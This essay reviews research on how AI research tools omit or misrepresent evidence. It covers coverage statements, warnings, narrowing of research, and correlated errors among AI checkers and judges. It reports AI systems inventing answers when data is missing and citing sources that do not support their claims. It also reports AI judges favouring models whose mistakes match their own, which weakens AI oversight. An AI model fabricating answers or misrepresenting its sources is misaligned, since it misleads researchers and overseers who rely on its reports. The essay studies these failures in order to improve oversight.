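Even if a system finds every relevant document, its summary leaves out most of what they contain. In *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, an essay in the journal *eLife*, Spitale and Germani (2026) propose that AI literature tools report how much information they have removed and how easily a reader could recover it.

They argue that shortening a summary makes it more valuable up to a point and then suddenly makes it nearly worthless. They write the value of a summary of length L as

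V(L) = R(L) × U(L) / C(L)

R is how much of the source material a reader can reconstruct, C is the attention it takes to read, and U is whether the reader can safely act on it. As the summary gets shorter, C falls steadily and R falls slowly at first, so the value rises. U stays near 1 until the summary loses the conditions under which its claims hold, and then it drops sharply. Cutting "reduced pain in adults under 40 for six weeks" to "reduces pain" removes seven words but changes the claim. The length at which U drops depends on the reader, because someone choosing which papers to open needs less detail than someone writing a clinical guideline. The formula is an illustration, and Spitale and Germani don't measure any of its terms.

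They do have evidence that summaries lose these conditions. In a study of 4,900 AI summaries of scientific papers, which they cite, three models overgeneralized in 26 to 73 percent of their summaries. Since a tool can't know who will eventually read its summary, they want it to report three measures that don't depend on the reader:

- *Coverage* is the share of the summary's claims that link to a source. This is different from a collection's coverage.
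- *Depth* is the effort needed to get from a claim to the passage behind it. A link to a forty-page report does worse than a link to the right paragraph.
- *Warrant* is whether the source supports the claim.

Current tools do worst on warrant. Spitale and Germani cite a test of 14 models working as research agents, in which over 94 percent of the links worked but the sources supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims they were cited for. When the agents made 150 searches instead of two, this support fell by about 42 percent. So a longer list of sources can indicate weaker evidence for each claim.

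These measures would make AI summaries easier to check, but they don't do everything the proposal promises. None of them counts what a summary removed. They also cover only the claims in the summary, so an account of a contented mill town could score perfectly if every sentence linked to the right typed letter. A negative claim such as "no record of a strike" has no supporting passage to link to. The nearest equivalent is a link to the search log, which is part of a coverage statement.

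Spitale and Germani worry most about people reusing summaries for unintended purposes. They call this a prediction because nobody has tracked an AI summary from the original question to the document where it ends up. If they are right, people who copy the top of an answer will often leave out a limitation stated at the bottom. So "the search found no mention of a strike" is safer to copy than "there was no strike" with a footnote.

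### Whether readers would take any notice

One objection to coverage statements is that people ignore warnings. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a trial in which 186 medical students diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then saw advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. The half who also saw the standard warning changed their diagnosis in 15.9 percent of cases, compared with 15.3 percent for those who saw no warning. However, students took the advice so rarely that a warning could not have reduced the rate much, and the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

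Lower trust in a chatbot doesn't necessarily make people more careful about when to rely on it. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), messages about the risks of health chatbots reduced trust in them. But participants who saw the messages were about as confident as the others in their decisions about when to rely on a chatbot (3.85 versus 3.97 on a five-point scale).

Other evidence against warnings is weaker than it looks. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, reports that disclaimers can backfire because some people take them as a sign of honesty, but this rests on comments from some of the 52 respondents. The disclaimer's position had no significant effect on the ratings. Respondents who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the version rated most influential, so the ratings can't have measured influence very well.

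All these warnings were general, and the case for coverage statements depends on specific warnings working better. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed the research and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one study they helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. Links to sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because they made checking easier. The review describes the evidence on targeted warnings as still limited.

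*You Always Get an Answer* (Kaate, Salminen and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a coverage statement. In it, 54 participants questioned a chatbot that played a typical member of a group of survey respondents. The survey had no answer to one question, about using AI to write social media posts. The chatbot sometimes said so, sometimes made up an answer, and sometimes did both. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows how many participants correctly concluded that there was no answer.

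| The chatbot's reply | Participants | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted that it had no data, with no invented answer | 25 | 24 (96%) |
| Admitted that it had no data but also invented an answer | 14 | 9 (64%) |
| Did not mention the lack of data | 15 | 4 (27%) |

A plain statement about missing data seems to have worked very well here, but much less well when the chatbot went on to answer anyway. In one such reply, the chatbot said that the survey gave no clear indication, then listed percentages on a related subject. The comparison wasn't randomized, because the chatbot's behaviour determined which reply each participant got, and the groups are small. Two thirds of the participants were researchers, who may read such statements more carefully than most people. Still, the large differences suggest that a coverage statement should come before the general background about mill towns, or replace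 it.

Companies may not adopt such statements by choice. Blanchard and colleagues think an organization's chatbot is unlikely to tell users, unprompted, that it has no data on a subject. The organization that posts the disclaimer is usually also advertising the chatbot as reliable.

### How often to warn

If a chatbot warned about missing evidence in every answer, its users would soon learn to skip the warning. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested a browser tool that warns people about risks in their chatbot conversations, cites research showing that people pay less and less attention to repeated security warnings. It recommends cutting redundant warnings and focusing on serious ones.

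Selective warnings could be more informative than a warning on every answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that missing records could seriously change 50 of every 1,000 answers. If all 1,000 carry a warning, only 5 percent of the warnings matter. If the system instead flags 80 percent of the 50 serious cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 950, it will issue about 88 warnings, and 40 of them, or 46 percent, will matter. But ten answers with serious gaps will carry no warning.

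How well an AI system's warnings work depends on how accurately it places them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this in a task where people decided whether to accept an AI system's answers. When researchers hedged all the wrong answers and no others, acceptance of the wrong answers fell from 59 to 34 percent, while acceptance of the correct ones hardly changed. When the system placed its own hedges, 69 percent of them were on wrong answers. Acceptance fell from 57 to 41 percent for the wrong answers it hedged and from 87 to 49 percent for the correct answers it hedged, and rose from 56 to 62 percent for the wrong answers it left unhedged. None of the differences with the system's own hedges was statistically significant, so the last two changes are only a hint that poorly placed hedges do harm.

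One participant interviewed for *U-Lens* (2026), a tool that marks doubtful sentences, feared the same harm, that the marks would lead people to "ignore other places that might have errors". A note that a newspaper is missing from the sources could likewise make the rest of an answer look verified.

One advantage of coverage statements over the hedges in these experiments is that they needn't depend on a model's estimate of its own confidence. Software can use the search log to detect when an answer rules out an event after a search of 3 percent of the relevant letters, or when all its sources come from one council's website. A rule based on such facts might place warnings more precisely than a confidence score, though nobody appears to have compared the two.

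Any comparison would have to penalize evasive answers as well as misleading ones. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) asked chatbots about places where an official weather alert was in force, and counted how often they denied that there was any alert or hazard. One version had a perfect score of 0 percent because in all 69 cases it only asked what the user was preparing for and gave no guidance about the location. The study rightly leaves it out of the comparison. The opposite mistake is to score an answer only on the facts it contains, which gives developers no reason to make their systems mention gaps. *Relevance is not enough* (2026), which evaluates answers to high-stakes scientific questions, avoids this by marking an answer as incomplete if it leaves out what remains unknown.

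### When an estimate looks too exact

The 46 percent chance of a short strike depends on two guesses. If the share of similar mills with a strike is between 30 and 70 percent, and the search's chance of finding one is between 10 and 30 percent, the result could be anywhere from 23 to 68 percent. A user who sees only "46 percent" could mistake it for a measurement and wouldn't know how wide the range is. The result counts that some AI search tools display can mislead in the same way.

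Numbers can still help. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research from before language models in which showing a system's confidence as a percentage helped people make better decisions and judge when to trust it. But more detail is not always better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw a model's uncertainty marked word by word were more confident in their own final answers than people who saw it marked on the relations between statements. The two groups were about equally confident in the model's answers.

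One solution is to report how much the search changed the odds rather than the final probability. Across the range of guesses about this search, finding nothing cuts the odds of a short strike by only 10 to 30 percent. Nearly all the uncertainty in the final figure comes from the starting guess, which the search did not improve. "This search barely changes the odds" is therefore vaguer than "46 percent" but more accurate.

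An answer can give counts exactly, such as that a chatbot can search 75,000 of 1.5 million files. An estimate of recall or of the number of missing records should come with a range and a few words on the method, such as "based on a sample of 400 letters". For a judgment about direction, words are usually enough.

Developers can also test whether a system's estimates are reliable. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and Li, 2026) gives an AI agent a topic and has it search for passages from a document that covers the topic thoroughly, such as a Wikipedia article. It then compares what the agent found with the whole document and scores how well the agent estimated what it had missed. This would expose an agent that reports finding nearly everything when it found half. The test can't check estimates of what the document itself leaves out, because there is no complete record to compare them with. An archive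 that has never counted its boxes has the same problem, so a chatbot has no basis for giving a percentage and should say that nobody knows how much is missing.

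## What incomplete records mean for AI-assisted research and oversight

### The 1808 sketchbook

An AI agent can lead a researcher to a record that the agent can't read. In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, Humphries (2026) describes asking OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra who made an anonymous 1808 sketchbook now at Yale University. The drawings show a journey from Montreal to Fort William, a fur-trading post on Lake Superior, and back. The model named the artist in 22 minutes, after Humphries had spent many hours on the question since 2022 without success.

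Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) describes how the model made the identification. The diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur trader, records on 6 June 1808 that a French viscount named Chabot was leaving for the interior. A drawing in the sketchbook, dated two days later, shows Chaudière Falls, at what is now Ottawa. The model then found a footnote in a 2014 doctoral thesis that mentions a diary of Chabot's trip, which survives on microfilm. The model couldn't open the diary but predicted it would confirm that the sketchbook was Chabot's, so Humphries ordered copies. The handwriting matched the sketchbook's captions. In the entry for 18 June, Chabot described Fort St. Joseph from the same viewpoint as one of the drawings and wrote "I made a sketch".

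Abe Zettek and Shawn Patterson had identified Chabot about two years earlier, as Humphries reported in *The Implications of Fast History* (2026), although Humphries had thought a human would be unlikely to replicate this work. Zettek, the curator at Fort William Historical Park in Ontario, later found the diary too. Zettek and Patterson had been working on a physical exhibit and had put nothing about the artist online.

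The agent got as far as the microfilm because texts it could read referred to it. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 also named Chabot, in about 35 minutes, but it missed the diary, so it offered no way to confirm the answer. Chabot was also easier to trace than most travellers, because a viscount in the company of leading fur traders was likely to be mentioned in someone's diary. If one of the men paddling the canoes had made the drawings, there might have been no diary entry, thesis or footnote. Agents will probably find undigitized records about prominent people much more often than those about other people.

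Humphries had picked the sketchbook partly because the question had no answer online, but an answer already existed offline. A researcher who asks an agent for unsolved problems may likewise get some that a curator solved years ago. Checking is easy when there is an obvious person to ask, and an email to the museum at Fort William would have settled this question. But Humphries learned of the earlier work only because Zettek got in touch after the first post.

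### How AI could narrow research

Milligan found that Canadian doctoral students moved towards searchable newspapers long before chatbots existed. An agent that answers a question in 22 minutes makes a month in an archive seem even harder to justify. This shift can reinforce itself, because archives tend to scan what researchers already use, and later models learn from the resulting studies. There might eventually be ten studies of the mill managers' typed letters and none of the residents' handwritten ones.

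The largest measurement of AI's effect on the breadth of research concerns natural science. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) searched 41.3 million papers published since 1980 and identified 310,957 that used AI methods. They converted each paper into a point in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how far samples of papers spread out. The AI papers spread out 4.63 percent less than the others. Scientists used AI most in areas with plenty of data, while funding priorities hardly affected where they used it. Scientists also have a personal incentive to follow the data, because those who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations.

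Hao and colleagues conclude that AI shrinks the range of topics that science studies by 4.63 percent, which goes beyond what they measured. AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of the total. Tightly grouped AI papers don't reduce the range of topics that the other 99 percent cover, unless scientists wrote the AI papers instead of papers on neglected topics. Most of the AI papers also used older machine learning, not chatbots, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause.

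Two other studies had similar results. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) found less variety of topics in AI-based research. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) found that US grant proposals with more AI involvement more closely resembled work the agencies had recently funded.

However, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found little sign that the range of topics had narrowed in 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The variety of topics in physics and mathematics stayed flat after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In computer science, it had already been falling for years. In the health and life sciences, much of an apparent drop came from standard wording about licences and authors' contributions, and removing 105 stock phrases brought the trend closer to flat.

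But their measure could easily miss the loss of rare topics. It averages the difference between pairs of papers, and two papers picked at random nearly always differ. If a discipline had 1,000 equally common topics and 100 of them disappeared, the chance that two papers share a topic would rise only from 0.10 to 0.11 percent, so the average would barely move.

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, found that research had broadened. They followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedical fields. The share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4 percent in 2022 to 35.5 percent in 2025, well above the earlier trend, and papers in the major fields spread more evenly across topics. AI may not be the cause, because the scientists whose writing looked most AI-assisted already ranged more widely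 before chatbots were common.

Together, these results don't support the claim that AI has already narrowed science as a whole. They also don't rule out a drift towards digital evidence, since a scientist can enter a new field and still choose its best-documented questions. None of the studies recorded whether a question needed undigitized sources. Historians could test for this drift more directly by comparing how often theses from before and after 2022 cite archive files that aren't online.

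AI could also narrow research through its answers, because people can't follow up a claim they never see. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, put questions on 155 topics to 27 models and sorted 70 million claims from the answers into groups with the same meaning. They measured variety as

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the claims that fall in group i. D is the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety. If a model makes four claims equally often, D is 4. If it makes one of them 97 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent of the time, D is about 1.2.

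The variety in AI answers grew substantially over about three years of new models, which counts against the fear that these answers are steadily becoming the same. But every system still offered less variety than the top 40 pages of a Google search. Letting models retrieve web pages increased variety, though more for the United States than for countries with less varied sources. On country-specific topics, what the models had learned in training reflected English Wikipedia more than the local-language Wikipedia.

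D counts both true and false claims, so false ones may account for some of the web's lead. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) looked only at valid answers and found that leading models often repeated a few standard ones even when many others were available.

### When one AI checks another

Auditors, courts and regulators who use AI to review records also face the problem that the organisation under review often controls which records they get. Suppose a safety inspector asks a factory for its maintenance records and receives 20,000 digital reports, while the workers' handwritten fault book stays in a drawer. An AI system could read every report and correctly find no mention of a cracked valve that the fault book describes. A second system given the same reports would find the same thing, but this would not be evidence about what the fault book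 contains.

A second system may also add less than expected on the reports it does have. Say that 1,000 of the reports describe a problem and that each of two AI checkers misses 20 percent of them. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. If their errors are identical, both miss the full 20 percent and the second checker adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between:

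share both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each checker misses, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The table applies the formula to two checkers that each miss 20 percent.

| Correlation between errors | Problems both miss | Share of one checker's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
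| 0.4 | 10.4% | 48% |
| 1 (identical) | 20% | 0% |

When Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open-weight models to judge true and false statements, the correlation between two models' errors was about 0.25. So a second checker is worth having, but it leaves twice as many problems undetected as it would if the errors were independent.

Choosing the second model from a different company barely helped. In one test, which read the models' internal activity instead of their answers, mixing model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another way of reading the activity. The accuracy of each model matters more than whether they come from different companies. If each of the inspector's checkers missed 10 percent of the problems instead of 20, the share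 that both missed would fall from 8 percent to about 3, at a correlation of 0.25.

More accurate models may share more of their errors, however. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the mistakes of 130 models. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so the comparison has to remove chance agreement:

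similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these two models match on 91 percent of questions, their similarity is 0.5. The researchers' own measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models favour and how strongly. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, compared models from different developers within each group, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern in another large set of models.

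Goel and colleagues also examined AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. Nine judges graded answers from 39 models without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked a small model from its own family right 71 percent of the time and a larger Llama model right 67 percent of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 percent to 41 percent). A judge is apparently more likely to accept a mistake it would have made itself, so an AI summary of a case file could get a good mark from a model that misreads the file in the same way.

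These correlations come from multiple-choice tests of models that are now old, and Goel and colleagues point out that they don't establish cause. The reason for the trend is also unsettled, though shared training text may explain it, as it may explain the overlapping errors that the four models made about writing systems.

Adding many more checkers doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, and the number of independent votes that nine such judges are worth is

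9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

On one set of 1,000 questions, all nine judges were wrong 51 times, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel did no better than its best single member. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people often disagree about such sentences, so some of the "errors" are debatable. But the result was similar when the judges instead chose the better of two answers.

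How often models fail together varies a lot between subjects. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 17 models failed on 5.2 percent of the questions in a mathematics test, but at least one of 52 models was right on every one of 130 graduate-level science questions. On the benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but the figure suggests that a lone dissenting answer, which a majority vote discards, is worth a human reviewer's attention.

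### Safeguards and their costs

People who know the material can catch errors that another model would probably miss. In one session about *Der Giftpilz*, ChatGPT gave Waddington a working link to what it described as a scholarly resource. The link led to a neo-Nazi edition of the book, with a tribute to its publisher as a martyr. Waddington recognised this only on opening the file. Checking that the link worked and the title matched would not have revealed the problem.

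Access to archives matters as much as expertise. The answer about the sketchbook took 22 minutes, but confirming it required archives to copy the diary and a historian to read it. If agents start producing hundreds of such leads, archives with two or three paid staff won't be able to follow up on all of them. Researchers can reduce the burden by requesting only the records that could change a conclusion.

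Random sampling uses people's time more efficiently, and an inspector with two AI checkers needs it in two places. One is among the reports that neither checker flagged. If the checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.25, both will miss 80 of the 1,000 reports that describe a problem, and an inspector who reads only flagged reports will never see those 80. Reading a random 1,000 of the roughly 19,000 unflagged reports would turn up about four of them, enough to show that the checkers had missed some problems but too few to estimate the number precisely.

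No sample of the digital files can include the fault book, so the inspector needs a different kind of sample. The inspector could pick 20 dates at random and ask to see everything the factory's staff wrote on those days, on paper or otherwise. This requires a site visit, and it fails if someone hides the book.

Checking a random sample by hand can also correct an AI system's figures. Suppose a system labels 12 percent of 10,000 letters as complaints, and a historian reads 400 of them at random. If the system labelled 11 percent of the 400 as complaints and the historian finds 16 percent, the system's figure is about 5 points too low, and the corrected estimate is 17 percent. In *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026) demonstrate a version of this method on the incomes of 3,271 taxpayers in Stockholm in 1920. A simple program assigned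 each person a gender based on their name and misclassified a third of the women as men. This made women's typical income appear to be 49 percent of men's, rather than the true 44 percent. Using the true gender of 326 people chosen at random, the researchers corrected the estimate to 44 percent, with a margin of error 36 percent narrower than the sample alone would have given.

The method works even if the AI system is inaccurate, though an inaccurate system adds little precision. It requires a random sample drawn from the boxes as well as the scans, because otherwise it will correct the system's misreadings but not the skew in what the archive scanned. Even then, a sample can only estimate how common something is, and it would probably miss a single warning about the boiler.

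Software can log what an AI system searched automatically and with little effort. These logs supply the facts for a coverage statement, and they let a later reviewer see that nobody searched the county archive or that a court database failed to load. Preserving a full record is harder. *Scholarship Will Soon Be Much Harder to Save* (Cohen, 2026) describes research tools such as Claude Science, which combine database searches, stored instructions, computing power and several AI agents. Libraries that want later scholars to be able to check such work must preserve far more than the finished article. One of the agents, called The Reviewer, looks for errors such as invented citations as the work proceeds. That is useful, but an agent that checks a draft's citations may not notice a source the draft leaves out.

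A full log should include copies of the documents the system retrieved, since the same search may return different ones next year. Keeping copies takes storage and may raise copyright problems. A log held by a regulator or court can also reveal an informant's name or the direction of an investigation, so somebody has to control who reads it.

Scanning can fill gaps if archives choose records for that purpose. The mill town's archive has 30 typed letters online, 6 of them complaints. Suppose it scans 60 of the 750 handwritten letters, chosen at random, and 52 are complaints. Weighting the two groups by their totals in the archive, 250 typed and 750 handwritten, then gives the correct share of complaints, 70 percent, with a margin of error of about 7 points. If the archive scanned the other 220 typed letters instead, the online collection would still be skewed toward typed letters.

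Sixty letters cost little to scan, but a large programme of such scanning would serve fewer readers per page than passenger lists do, and an archive that depends on family historians' fees can't ignore that. It could instead set aside a fixed part of its scanning budget for such records. Agents could help decide how to spend some of it. Software could record each reference an agent makes to a diary or file it can't open, so that archives could see which undigitized series researchers keep needing. The resulting list would be biased towards records already mentioned online, like Chabot's diary, so archives would also need to open some boxes at random.
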